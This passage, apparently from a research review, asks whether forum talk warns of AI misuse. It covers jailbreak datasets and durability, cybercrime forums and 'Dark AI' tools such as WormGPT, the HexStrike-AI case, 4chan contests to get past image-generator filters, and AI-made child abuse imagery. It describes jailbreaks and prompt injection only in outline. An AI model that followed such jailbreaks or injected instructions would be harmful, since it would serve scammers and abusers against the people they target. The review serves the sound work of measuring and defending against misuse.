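$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

The effect size is zero if neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 if the groups do not overlap. Of 36 comparisons, 33 had negligible effects. The largest effect was 0.20, for length, meaning a successful jailbreak message was longer than a normal message about 60% of the time. Creo and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks in practice are no more complex than everyday requests and that users seem "stuck" at that level.

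The trends over time come from WildChat alone, because the other datasets had no dates or covered only short events. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly level. The chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 (a delta of −0.217) and mostly stayed that way, which Creo et al. and Zhao et al. both attribute to an OpenAI model update. This suggests that people kept trying at about the same rate but with less success.

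The definition limits how widely that finding applies. A polite request for help with a phishing email would count as normal because it contains nothing toxic, while a user who swears at the chatbot until it swears back would count as a successful jailbreaker. Shen and colleagues started from prompts that people had labelled as jailbreaks, and found that they were 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts on average and grew longer through 2023. Hughes and colleagues, in their research on cybercrime forums, also saw methods become more elaborate by 2026. So the supposed ceiling on complexity probably comes in large part from counting rude conversations as jailbreaks.

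The falling toxicity poses a similar problem. GPT-3.5's June version probably caused it, yet Shen and colleagues found that their jailbreaks worked almost as well on that version as on its predecessor (67.1% of forbidden questions answered, against 68.5%). The new model apparently gave fewer toxic replies to users in general without resisting jailbreaks much better. A provider that took the drop as a sign that forum jailbreaks had stopped working would have been wrong for several months.

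### What open logs can stand in for

Chat logs like WildChat can show which public jailbreaks ordinary people pick up, how they change the wording, and roughly when a prompt becomes popular or fades, but they are poor evidence of when a jailbreak first reached a provider. WildChat's users are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's, so a jailbreak will normally appear in WildChat after it has been used elsewhere, often long after. Estimates based on WildChat will therefore usually overstate the time between online discussion of a jailbreak and its first use.

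WildChat's users are also not typical. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat, running from March 2023 to July 2025, with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that WildChat's users resembled the most active Copilot users, and they warn against treating them as representative. This bias could make jailbreaks either more or less common in WildChat than elsewhere. Not needing an account must appeal to people who are afraid of losing theirs, and for that reason Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakHunter*, expect more jailbreak attempts on anonymous public services than on commercial ones. But a professional fraudster is unlikely to click through a notice saying that researchers will publish the conversation.

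Counting people is also difficult. The larger release identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address, and after cleaning it has 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each. Many of these addresses must belong to people who also appear under another address. To remove shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped 3,099 addresses that had produced 677,000 conversations. That was reasonable for their purpose, but someone studying abuse would want to examine those addresses before discarding them. They also ended their main analysis at September 2024 because large volumes of automated-looking traffic appear after that. If a researcher tested a published set of jailbreaks on the free service, the test would look like a sudden wave of misuse in these logs.

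### Matching the posts to the logs

No published study seems to have matched dated jailbreak posts to dated chatbot conversations and reported which came first. The closest is JailbreaksOverTime, but Piet and colleagues built it as a dataset for testing detectors and simulated much of its attack timeline from votes on JailbreakChat.

A researcher could do a modest version of the missing study with the public datasets. They would take the families from JailbreakHub, drop the entries that are not reusable jailbreaks, and record the first post for each family on each platform. They would then search WildChat for messages that share long passages with these jailbreaks. Levenshtein distance over whole messages would work badly, because a user who pastes a jailbreak usually adds a request of their own.

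The main obstacle is that most of the largest families of jailbreak prompts appeared in public before WildChat's logs begin. Nine of the 11 largest had appeared by 9 April 2023, when the first release starts. The later release reaches back to 9 March, but using it would still leave six with earlier posts. For those families, a first use in the logs soon after recording began would be very little evidence of when use began. Most of the usable evidence would have to come from the roughly 120 small families, many of which may never appear in the logs.

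The "Anarchy" family would be the most interesting single case. Shen and colleagues' analysis lists "Alphabreak" among the words that distinguish this family, and Zhao and colleagues' table includes a jailbreak of that name with 72 users. The family's first recorded Discord post came only six days before WildChat's recording started, so the logs cover nearly the whole time it was in circulation. If some of those 72 users were active before late July, the jailbreak was in use while its owners were still keeping it off public sites, and anyone reading only the open web would have learned of it too late. If all of them came afterward, the public posts gave some warning, at least of use by outsiders. The released data already include the dates needed to settle this.

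Two additions would make the results easier to trust. The first is a comparison with the 13,735 ordinary prompts that Shen and colleagues collected from the same sources. If prompts for writing cover letters pass from posts to conversations with the same lag as jailbreaks, the lag reflects how prompts spread in general. The second is a search of the logs for jailbreaks that resemble no post, which the study needs in order to estimate what share of the jailbreaks in use were posted online. Jin and colleagues built JailbreakHunter partly for this kind of search, because they believed that malicious users often keep their best prompts to themselves. It is a visual tool that lets an analyst filter conversations for harmful replies and compare the users' messages with 666 publicly reported jailbreaks.

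The online game Tensor Trust gives an idea of what can be learned from paired dates. Players write instructions for a language model to protect a pretend bank account, and try to break into other players' accounts by sending text that makes the model ignore its instructions. They can read every attack they have received. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, used 563,349 dated records to compare the attacks players received with similar ones that were circulating at the same time but never reached them. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence and 0.03% of the comparison texts.

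Players rarely reused attacks that had failed, and those who were already attacking others did most of the copying. If the same holds for jailbreak forums, a post that readers have confirmed to work deserves much more attention than an untested one, and its first users will be people who were already trying. But even in this closed game, where everything is recorded, only 23.2% of the successful break-ins that Chen and colleagues analysed used a text the attacker had received beforehand. The analogy is also limited because the game permits and rewards attacks, and the players targeted each other.

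### How quickly models fall and how long jailbreaks last

All the firmly dated evidence so far comes from 2023 and early 2024, when jailbreaks were easy to write and kept working for a long time. Shen and colleagues measured how long by testing successive versions of GPT-3.5 with 390 forbidden questions, wrapped in 55 jailbreaks from the large families. They repeated each question five times.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak (average) | Answered with the best jailbreak |
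|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

A jailbreak posted on 8 January that worked on the June version but not the November one therefore lasted between 156 and 302 days. By November, an average jailbreak worked less often than asking directly. The model would refuse even "what is 1 + 1" when the question was placed inside a jailbreak, which led Shen and colleagues to suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves. But lightly reworded versions regained much of the lost success rate, so the techniques still worked even though the original wording no longer did. Three prompts from the small families also still worked more than 80% of the time, perhaps because fewer people had noticed them.

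Public jailbreaks for the big commercial models now stop working much sooner. Hughes and colleagues estimate that they have lasted a few days to a week since late 2024. Their figure reflects what forum users experienced, while Shen and colleagues' comes from laboratory tests, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a fall from months to days is too large for the difference in method to explain. The cause is less clear. Providers may be reading the forums and blocking the jailbreaks they find there, or they may be catching them in their own traffic. Forum discussion would be a useful warning in the first case but would add little in the second, and only the providers know which is right.

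The best recent figures on how soon someone breaks a new model are in hours of expert work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests models with developers' cooperation. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request in every system they examined. For requests related to biological weapons, however, the time needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, described a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

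A skilled person who needs seven hours to jailbreak a new model could still do it on the day the model is released. But they may not publish the result, and they have more reason to keep it quiet as the work gets harder. The hours of expert work therefore can't be used to estimate how many days pass between a model's release and its first public jailbreak, and there seems to be no regular record of those dates.

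A person who needs seven hours to jailbreak a closed model spends most of that time sending it requests that fail, and the provider receives all of them before there is anything to post online. For the best-protected models, the earliest sign of a new jailbreak is therefore more likely to be in the provider's own logs than on a forum.

### Where the sharing went

JailbreakChat, one of the sites that Shen and colleagues watched, stopped adding prompts after May 2023 and is no longer maintained. Another, the subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak, grew from about 13,500 members when they collected its posts to more than 229,000 on 18 December 2025, when Reddit banned it. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, Reddit gave the members no warning and cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of its service. By then, X (formerly Twitter) had rewritten its terms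 to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026.

A few days after the Reddit ban, the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025) reported on an investigation by *WIRED*. A Reddit user had asked others to alter a photograph of a woman in a sari to show her in a bikini, and someone posted an AI-generated version. Reddit removed both posts after *WIRED* pointed them out, and said it had banned the subreddit. This may be the same ban, although Reddit's spokesperson referred to its rules on non-consensual intimate images.

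PiunikaWeb wrote that displaced members were filling Discord servers and moving prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can shut down. This is plausible, but it rests on a reporter's impression on the day of the ban. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 229,000 members moved elsewhere, and most had probably only ever read the posts. Secrecy also predated the ban. Discord members were guarding "Anarchy" in 2023, and Jin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that talk about jailbreaks was becoming more covert and that new ones were getting harder to find on public forums.

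The ban makes counts of jailbreak posts before and after it hard to compare, because posts on Reddit will have fallen sharply on 18 December 2025 whether or not chatbot misuse fell. The ban also means that when a jailbreak starts on an invitation-only server, outsiders will see the first post about it later, so misuse will more often appear to have come before any public discussion.

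## Cybercrime forums: how much talk about AI becomes use

Several studies suggest that only a small share of the talk about AI on cybercrime forums has turned into misuse, though nobody has measured that share. The studies also help explain why the number of posts is a poor guide to misuse. Cybercrime forums ought to be a better source of warnings than Reddit or Discord, where many of the people who swap jailbreaks are probably hobbyists. Forum members trade stolen accounts, malicious software and fraud methods, some of them for a living, and they have talked about AI since ChatGPT came out.

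### What members did with AI

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of hacking and fraud forums. They used 13 search terms, such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept whole threads. Removing threads that began before November 2022 left 97,895, the latest from 10 December 2025.

The 97,895 threads come to about 2,600 a month, but far fewer were about AI. Hughes and colleagues used a topic model, which groups texts with similar content, and it produced 122 topics. Only 11 concerned AI, and these never had more than 100 threads in a month. The model missed many threads, leaving 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI without a topic. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most of the 97,895 threads would still be about something else, presumably because words like "model" and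 "prompt" have many other uses.

Two of the researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They had picked 600 at random, and a language model had picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing it to a chatbot. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The threads the model picked were longer and more obviously about AI, but Hughes and colleagues warn that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. The random samples showed other uses of AI that were much more common.

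The language model also marked 106 threads as describing how AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. Someone monitoring the forums would want to see these threads, since they might reveal a new criminal ability. But when the researchers read them, the model's specific labels were almost always wrong.

The main criminal uses of AI were in businesses that already depended on volume. Forum members filled websites with generated text to attract search traffic and advertising money, ran fake social media accounts, and produced messages and images for romance scams. Some sold generated e-books. Many of these schemes earned a few hundred dollars a week at best and still took a lot of manual work, such as editing the text so that search engines would not rank it lower.

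Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. Forum members who could already program found chatbots useful, mostly in their day jobs or hobby projects. Beginners generally did better with the ready-made scripts that members have shared for years. When one member posted a method for disguising malware with DeepSeek's help, another replied that a threat analyst would celebrate if attackers really worked like this.

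In 2023 many members were excited about AI, but they became more sceptical as they tried the tools, and from mid-2025 they increasingly worried that it would take their programming jobs. A second sample, which runs to 10 July 2026, shows that members adopted Claude on a large scale from January 2026 for ordinary programming, including the kind that illegal businesses need. Beginners still struggled, and a typical thread now came from someone who had finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it.

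Forum members remained very interested in jailbreaks, even though these stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards work mainly by adding cost and trouble. Determined people get around them, but not cheaply or reliably enough to build a large business on a jailbreak. If so, a post asking for a jailbreak may be evidence that the safeguard is working. In May 2025 a member of the Russian-language forum Exploit.in offered to pay for a way around Claude's safeguards, and another member replied that Claude's developers had recently been offering $15,000 to $20,000 for one. A count of posts about jailbreaking Claude would include both messages, though neither describes how to do it.

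### Two more ways to count

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) used a different collection, from Flare, a threat-intelligence company that employs Paquette. They queried Flare's search tool about how forum users discussed AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. It returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 21 forums.

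The threads excluded in narrowing 12,707 to 163 were not necessarily harmless. Dupont and colleagues left out threads about AI-made sexual images because these came mostly from low-level forums and seemed peripheral to their question. They also excluded threads about supposedly profitable AI trading bots, which looked like attempts to cheat other criminals, and long lists of free AI tools. Of these, a company worried about image abuse would have wanted only the threads about sexual images.

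Dupont and colleagues sorted what they found in the 163 threads into themes. Misuse of mainstream products such as ChatGPT made up 24.4% of the occurrences, with jailbreaking alone at 12.8%. The market for criminal AI tools made up another 22.8%, and members' doubts and worries 17.6%. Some members had ambitious ideas, such as a chatbot that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised, but Dupont and colleagues judged that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025.

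Criminals may not describe their crimes in public. Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, measured how often they do. Their data came from a leaked copy of nulled.io, a forum with nearly 300,000 active users, and covered January 2015 to May 2016. A language model labelled the opening posts of about 121,000 threads as benign, crime-related, or "grey", meaning that the post might help someone commit a crime but did not clearly break the law.

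About 26% of opening posts were crime-related, 41% were grey, 30% were benign and the rest were unclear. Only 11% of users ever started a thread, and 37.5% of those posted something crime-related at least once, so about 4% of all users openly disclosed a crime this way. The true share is certainly higher, because Hoheisel and colleagues did not label replies or private messages. The labels are also approximate, matching human judgement on 83 of 100 test posts. A request for help compiling a spying program counted as crime-related whether or not its author ever used the program.

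Crime-related threads in their data attracted 58 replies on average, compared with 12 for benign threads, so a few popular threads can produce a large rise in posts without any rise in the number of people offering or seeking something illegal. The number of grey threads a user had started predicted private messaging better than the number of openly criminal ones did. The most useful conversations may therefore begin with posts that an analyst searching for explicit crime would skip.

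All of this happened on one forum, years before ChatGPT. Still, there is no obvious reason people would be more open about crimes that involve AI. They may well be less open, because a chatbot company can search its logs for whatever they describe.

### The rise and fall of WormGPT

WormGPT was the best known of the "Dark AI" chatbots that sellers promoted as free of safeguards, and its history shows how much forum talk can differ from actual use. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied this market in 2023 and identified 212 malicious AI services, no more than 14 of which were commercial products. The rest were projects open to anyone. Some of the 212 ran on ordinary AI hosting sites such as Poe and FlowGPT.

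Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023 to find commercial AI services for cybercrime. Only 25 listings advertised one. Of the 12 products with a known release date, two came out in April 2023 and ten in July and August, including WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and Evil-GPT. The release of so many similarly named products in two months suggests that sellers were copying one another's marketing, though they may also have discovered separately that people would pay for such tools.

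A completed sale of an AI crime tool doesn't show that anyone used it, and an advert is much weaker evidence of use. WormGPT's sales brought in more than $28,000 in two months, equivalent to roughly 230 monthly subscriptions at its listed price of €109. But when Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, they never received access to any of them. Other buyers had already complained on forums that they had paid for WormGPT and not received it.

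Some of the less famous products did work. Lin and colleagues obtained samples of nine of the 14 services, two of them free. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT produced working malicious code that antivirus scanners missed, and WolfGPT produced phishing emails that got past a spam filter. Most of the products in 2023 therefore worked, but ranking them by fame would have put two that failed to deliver near the top.

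At least four of the nine products ran on OpenAI's models, and sometimes the seller had added little more than a jailbreak. These sellers must have been misusing OpenAI's service before they had anything to advertise. Their adverts came too late to warn of that first use but could still have warned OpenAI about later customers, though this would have helped only if somebody had acted on the warning. Sellers also hosted a free demonstration copy of one such product on Poe, and it stayed available the whole time Lin and colleagues watched it, from July 2023 to March 2024.

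It is less certain which model WormGPT ran on. A member of Dread claimed in May 2025 that it had only passed customers' requests to ChatGPT with a jailbreak attached. But Hughes and colleagues quote a post about a product they don't name, which may be WormGPT. In that post, the product's apparent developers conceded that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and wrote that it used GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model. If WormGPT ran on that model, OpenAI's logs would contain none of its customers' requests.

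The developers also complained in that post that the press had exaggerated what they had built. Press coverage seems to have produced much of the talk about these products. In January 2025 a member of XSS, a Russian-language forum, wrote that GhostGPT was all over the news but he couldn't find it, and asked whether it existed. Another member thought it was a Telegram bot connected to a jailbroken ChatGPT. The next month somebody asked for a link to "darkGPT", and someone replied that the name sounded like marketing aimed at beginners. An analyst who counted these threads would record growing criminal interest in both products, but the members had probably read about them in the same articles as the analyst.

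Forum members also kept discussing WormGPT after it was gone. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI tools mentioned in 50 threads from 2025. WormGPT came up in 13 of those threads, more than any other tool, and FraudGPT was second with nine. By then the member of Dread was warning others to avoid both as scams and saying that WormGPT no longer existed. Ranking tools by mentions would have made WormGPT the leading AI threat of 2025, about two years after its sellers took the researchers' money.

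Hughes and colleagues found that WormGPT never came up in more than 25 threads at a time in their much larger archive, and that interest in Dark AI had been falling since early 2024. The two studies don't really conflict, because Dupont and colleagues searched specifically for malicious uses of AI, so criminal products make up a large share of their small collection.

The most successful criminal use shows the opposite pattern. Threads about generating articles automatically peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think members may have had less to discuss once they had compared notes and found a reliable method. If they are right, posts about this kind of misuse became rarer as the misuse became common.

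### HexStrike-AI

In September 2025, forum talk finally seemed to have given early warning of a serious AI-assisted attack. The case involves HexStrike-AI, free software that lets models such as Claude and GPT operate more than 150 security tools. The security researcher Muhammad Osama created it for people who test their own or their clients' defences.

On 26 August 2025 the software company Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a family of devices that manage network traffic and remote access for large organisations. *HexStrike AI When LLMs Meet Zero Day Exploitation*, by the security company Check Point, reports that within 12 hours of the disclosure forum users were discussing how to attack the flaws with HexStrike-AI. Check Point called such discussion a source of "vital lead time" for defenders.

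The article is inconsistent about the timing. Its summary puts the chatter within hours of HexStrike-AI's release, while the main text counts from Citrix's disclosure. Readers can check only the second version because the article gives no release date for the tool. It also mixes reports of attacks with reports of posts, which are easier to judge separately.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
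| Attackers exploited the most serious of the three flaws | Backdoors on compromised devices | Confirmed, but this began before the disclosure |
| Forum users discussed attacking the flaws with HexStrike-AI | Screenshots of the posts | Confirmed |
| Sellers offered lists of vulnerable devices found with the tool | Posts showing "seemingly vulnerable" devices | The offers are confirmed, the contents are not |
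| Somebody broke into a device using HexStrike-AI | A post in Russian | Claimed |
| The tool cut the work from days to under ten minutes | Forum users' statements | Claimed |

The attacks that investigators had confirmed were already under way when the forum discussion began, so their lead time is negative. The lead time for attacks with HexStrike-AI can't be calculated because none has a confirmed date, though attackers may well have used the tool successfully. HexStrike-AI relies on an outside model, so a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI could have looked for matching requests in its logs. Any matches would be much better evidence of use than a claim on a forum.

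Some news coverage was more careful than Check Point, and some was less careful. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* described the people in the screenshots as "alleged threat actors", and The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Weaponize HexStrike AI* (2025) reported that they "claim" to have exploited the flaws. But the OECD's AI incident database recorded the attacks as fact. Its entry, *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), cites press articles and classifies the case as an incident with "realized harm". A researcher who took misuse dates from that database would find an AI-assisted attack that followed forum chatter by a few days, even though the chatter is the only evidence for the attack.

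The chatter probably didn't give defenders much extra time either. Citrix had told its customers to update their devices on the day of the disclosure, and Rapid7, another security company, planned to release a tool for finding vulnerable ones on 27 August. *Hackers use new HexStrike-AI tool to rapidly exploit n-day flaws* (2025) gives figures from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems. The number of devices still open to the most serious flaw fell from 28,000 to nearly 8,000 in the week to 2 September, around the time Check Point's findings reached the press. Most owners had evidently acted on the disclosure alone. Forum posts might have persuaded some of the others to hurry, but nobody has measured this.

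### The case for taking rising volumes seriously

Security companies tend to treat growing discussion of AI as a growing threat, and they have a commercial reason to. Check Point sells defences against the attacks it describes. In its HexStrike-AI article, it recommends AI-driven defence and dark-web monitoring, then invites readers to contact an expert. A company that publishes counts of forum posts also chooses the forums and search terms, and it may add forums during the year. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of an increase is due to changes in what the company collects rather than more discussion among criminals. Flare alone was gathering about 150,000 forum and market posts a day in November 2025, and a company with that many posts could find a rise in almost any subject.

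Security companies have an incentive to exaggerate criminals' use of AI, but some research by them or with their data finds little enthusiasm or use. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* (2025) reported that many forum users were still sceptical of AI and that attitudes had shifted only slightly since the previous year. Dupont and colleagues, who relied on Flare's data and staff, also found limited adoption. Vendors aren't the only source of exaggerated numbers. Dupont and colleagues cite a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that claimed 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, a figure that security professionals quickly debunked.

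Sceptics can overstate their evidence too. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* presents the work of Hughes and colleagues as an analysis of 100 million posts. The whole archive is that large, but Hughes and colleagues analysed only the 97,895 threads that matched their search, and read a few per cent of those closely. The headline also fits the period up to December 2025 better than the first half of 2026, when forum members adopted Claude widely. Hughes and colleagues are open critics of AI hype, which might make them readier to treat a success as trivial.

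Their own figures give some support to the security companies. The sample to December 2025 has 97,895 threads and the one to July 2026 has 175,290. If the two samples are comparable, matching threads rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000. Part of the increase may come from changes in the archive, from members posting AI-written text to earn reputation, or from AI becoming a normal thing to mention. But use also rose in those months, so a company that inferred more use from more talk would have been right in this case.

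But the count would not have shown what people used AI for. Most of the use was general programming help, which is hard to block. A provider would learn more from prices. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for AI-made sexual images of real people. They reason that customers pay only for what is hard to do themselves. A falling price could then mean that safeguards had weakened, even if the number of adverts stayed the same.

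Dupont and colleagues mention early evidence from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, that AI tools considerably increase the scale and profits of online scams. Chainalysis sells its services to investigators, so it too has an interest in the result. Still, payments to scammers are much closer to misuse than forum posts are, and this is probably the strongest evidence against the view that little has changed.

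### Who is missing from the forums

Hughes and colleagues used an archive of forums that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that it gives little insight into invitation-only groups or larger criminal organisations. This limitation particularly affects the evidence on deepfake fraud against companies. Forum members mostly speculated about it, while defenders have seen real attempts, which suggests that the people responsible work in professional groups that don't need a public forum.

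Forum talk about AI doesn't seem to become a reliable sign of use just because a forum's members are more skilled. Dupont and colleagues included Exploit.in, XSS and RAMP, which they describe as elite communities that people join by invitation or after vetting. They rated the technical level of 32% of the threads they studied as high, and in March 2025 members of Exploit.in persuaded its administrators to open a section for AI. Yet the researchers still found mostly experiments, doubts and disappointing products.

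Forum posts may also leave out successful methods, because someone with a profitable method has good reasons to keep it from competitors and the police. A forum user in the Cambridge archive wrote in 2023 that the successful minority "would never want to attract any attention". Members of the more advanced forums also warned one another that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with law enforcement, and one advised treating every chat with an AI as an interview at a police station. People this cautious are unlikely to describe on a forum what they did in those chats.

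Some of the people who post aren't criminals. Security companies and police forces have analysts on these forums who must post regularly to keep their cover, and Dupont and colleagues could not tell how many of the messages they studied came from these analysts. Dupont and colleagues also propose that the police flood forums with fake AI products and plant stories about criminals whose AI tools got them into trouble. This might slow adoption, but it would also mislead any AI company reading the forums for warnings.

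Hughes and colleagues argue that the forums would have shown it if skilled criminals had found a technical use for AI that really changed their business, because somebody would have started selling it as a tool or service and advertised it there. This is fairly convincing for crimes in which people make money by supplying other criminals. It is weaker for a group that earns more by keeping the method to itself, and it doesn't apply to state-sponsored hackers, who have no need to sell anything.

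Techniques discussed on the forums also often begin elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues point out that new kinds of attack rarely come from the criminal underground, which mostly adapts the work of universities, companies and governments. HexStrike-AI was a defender's tool before forum users took it up. On 9 July 2025 a member of XSS posted a link to an academic paper on a new way to jailbreak language models. The paper had been public since June, so a provider that followed the research could have started testing the method at least nine days before the post.

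## Image and video abuse: dated reconstructions

People who make fake sexual images often post them, and each image shows that somebody has already misused a model, though not always which one. Members of cybercrime forums seldom offer such proof that they have used AI in a crime. Journalists and researchers have used the posted images to date several cases.

### The Taylor Swift images

On 24 January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post stayed up for about 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views, according to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, which quotes The Verge.

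Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced the images to 4chan, a message board whose users post anonymously. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* reports that they appeared on 4chan in early January, then on Telegram, then on X. For weeks, 4chan users had held daily contests to get sexual pictures of famous women past the filters of image generators, including Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. Reporters at the news site 404 Media had seen the same images in a Telegram group a day before they spread widely on X.

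If wide harm began when the pictures flooded X, the 4chan posts came two to three weeks earlier and the Telegram posts one day earlier. Neither account shows whether the viral pictures were among those posted in early January or came from a later round of the contest. If they came later, the technique had still been circulating for weeks, but the pictures themselves may have been only a day or two old when they went viral.

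The online posts gave no advance warning of the misuse itself. Contestants posted pictures they had just generated, so the misuse happened shortly before anyone could read about it.

Posts like these are much better evidence than an advert for a criminal chatbot, because readers don't have to take the poster's word that a filter failed. But they are a by-product of misuse, so they cannot warn of the first use. They can warn of later uses if other people copy the method, and Bloomberg reports that some users of 4chan and similar forums did share tips. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the pictures came from copied prompts.

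Posts that are a by-product of misuse can still help a provider find cases it has missed. Microsoft could presumably have compared pictures from the 4chan thread with its own records and found the accounts that made them. But it isn't always obvious which company should look. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reported that Graphika had found a thread encouraging users to get round the safeguards of several tools, including DALL-E, but that OpenAI said nobody had made the Swift images with ChatGPT or its API. An OpenAI employee who read the thread and searched the logs for those two products might have found nothing.

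Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story spreading. It could probably have done so in early January if someone there had been reading 4chan. It is doubtful that blocking them earlier would have achieved much. Cristina López G., an analyst at Graphika, said the contestants saw each new restriction as another obstacle to defeat, and people were still requesting Swift images on 30 January.

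The thread was also a poor guide to who would be harmed most. Swift was not the contestants' most frequent target, and they also made pictures of Billie Eilish, Ariana Grande and Emma Watson. A reader of 4chan could have told Microsoft in early January that its filters were failing, but had no particular reason to expect a large number of Swift images on the 24th. The Telegram group would have been more useful to X. It gave only a day's notice, but it contained the files, which X could have used to block exact copies.

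### Three years of records on child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Unlike most such organisations, it may legally search for the material itself. Its analysts also read the darknet forums where offenders talk, so they see both what offenders discuss and the material that results.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says the organisation's analysts saw their first AI-generated images in the spring of 2023. The organisation published its first report on them that October. Videos followed in early 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* says the first examples were altered versions of existing footage, and the first fully synthetic video came shortly afterwards. It was crude, but the organisation calls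 it "our first warning about the direction of generative AI". This warning came from an early case of the misuse itself.

The Internet Watch Foundation recorded 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Because the 2024 total was so small, the two totals are more informative than the published increase of 26,385%. The 2025 total was about 5% of the criminal videos the organisation assessed that year. Both totals depend partly on where analysts looked, and both are probably too low. The foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that analysts label a video as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, and that they expect to mistake more synthetic material for camera footage as the tools improve.

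Even with these caveats, a rise from 13 to 3,443 must reflect a large real increase. Anyone who took the first crude videos seriously had between several months and nearly two years of warning before such videos became common, depending on when in 2025 one dates that change. The organisation did take them seriously, and in its second report, published in July 2024, it predicted the rapid escalation that followed in 2025.

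### What offenders expected

Offenders also make predictions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Harm without limits* quotes one who believed that within a year or two an agent would make whole films on request, with no need for technical skill. Another told a video maker that an agent would soon do the editing. The report does not date these posts and records no such use of agents, so nobody can check the predictions yet. The organisation itself expects agents to make it easier to build and run the websites that distribute the material, a use neither offender mentioned.

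Predictions from 2023 have had more time to come true. For *Artificial intelligence-produced child sexual abuse material*, Davy and Lundrigan of Anglia Ruskin University searched an archive of darknet abuse forums on 25 January 2024 for English-language results from 2023 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They found 19,951 results, of which nearly half were links and 9,238 were posts. The posts made up about 1.3% of all English posts on the forums that year. One of the ten forums that discussed AI supplied more than a third of the results.

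Davy and Lundrigan read a sample of 600 and found members teaching themselves from guides and tutorials, asking more experienced members for help and encouraging others to start. But some members lost interest once they knew an image was artificial, and one asked whether the site's managers would allow such images.

Members also hoped for more realistic and more extreme images, images that nobody could tell from photographs, and interactive videos and characters that would talk to them. Most of this has since happened. By 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts could often recognise an image as synthetic only because they knew the victim. In June 2025 the organisation received its first reports of AI-generated abuse images on chatbot services, where users could also act out conversations. These reports came between one and a half and two and a half years after the posts, which members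 wrote in 2023 but the paper does not date individually.

The forum members' forecasts look good because they would have been hard to get wrong. The members mostly expected AI to keep improving, as did nearly everyone who followed the subject, and they named no method and seldom gave a date. Specialists did about as well without using darknet forums. In January 2024, Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory said that researchers had predicted years earlier that harassment and non-consensual intimate images would be the most significant abuse of the technology.

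The forum discussion seems to have followed the release of the tools. Most of the practical talk that Davy and Lundrigan describe concerned software that people could already download. Image generators that anyone could run at home became widely available in the second half of 2022, and the Internet Watch Foundation found the first AI-generated abuse images a few months later. The forum members in the 2023 sample were learning to use those generators.

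The next step may be predictable in the same way. Offenders prefer open models, which *Harm without limits* puts several months behind the commercial ones. If the gap holds, today's commercial video models are a reasonable guide to what offenders will be able to do in some months. A person could make that forecast from product announcements alone.

Forum discussion adds evidence of demand. It shows which abilities people would misuse if they had them, which would help a developer decide what to test before a release. It is much weaker evidence of when the misuse will start. A proper test would compare dated predictions from the forums with predictions by people who had read only the technology news. Neither the Anglia Ruskin paper nor the Internet Watch Foundation's reports include this comparison.

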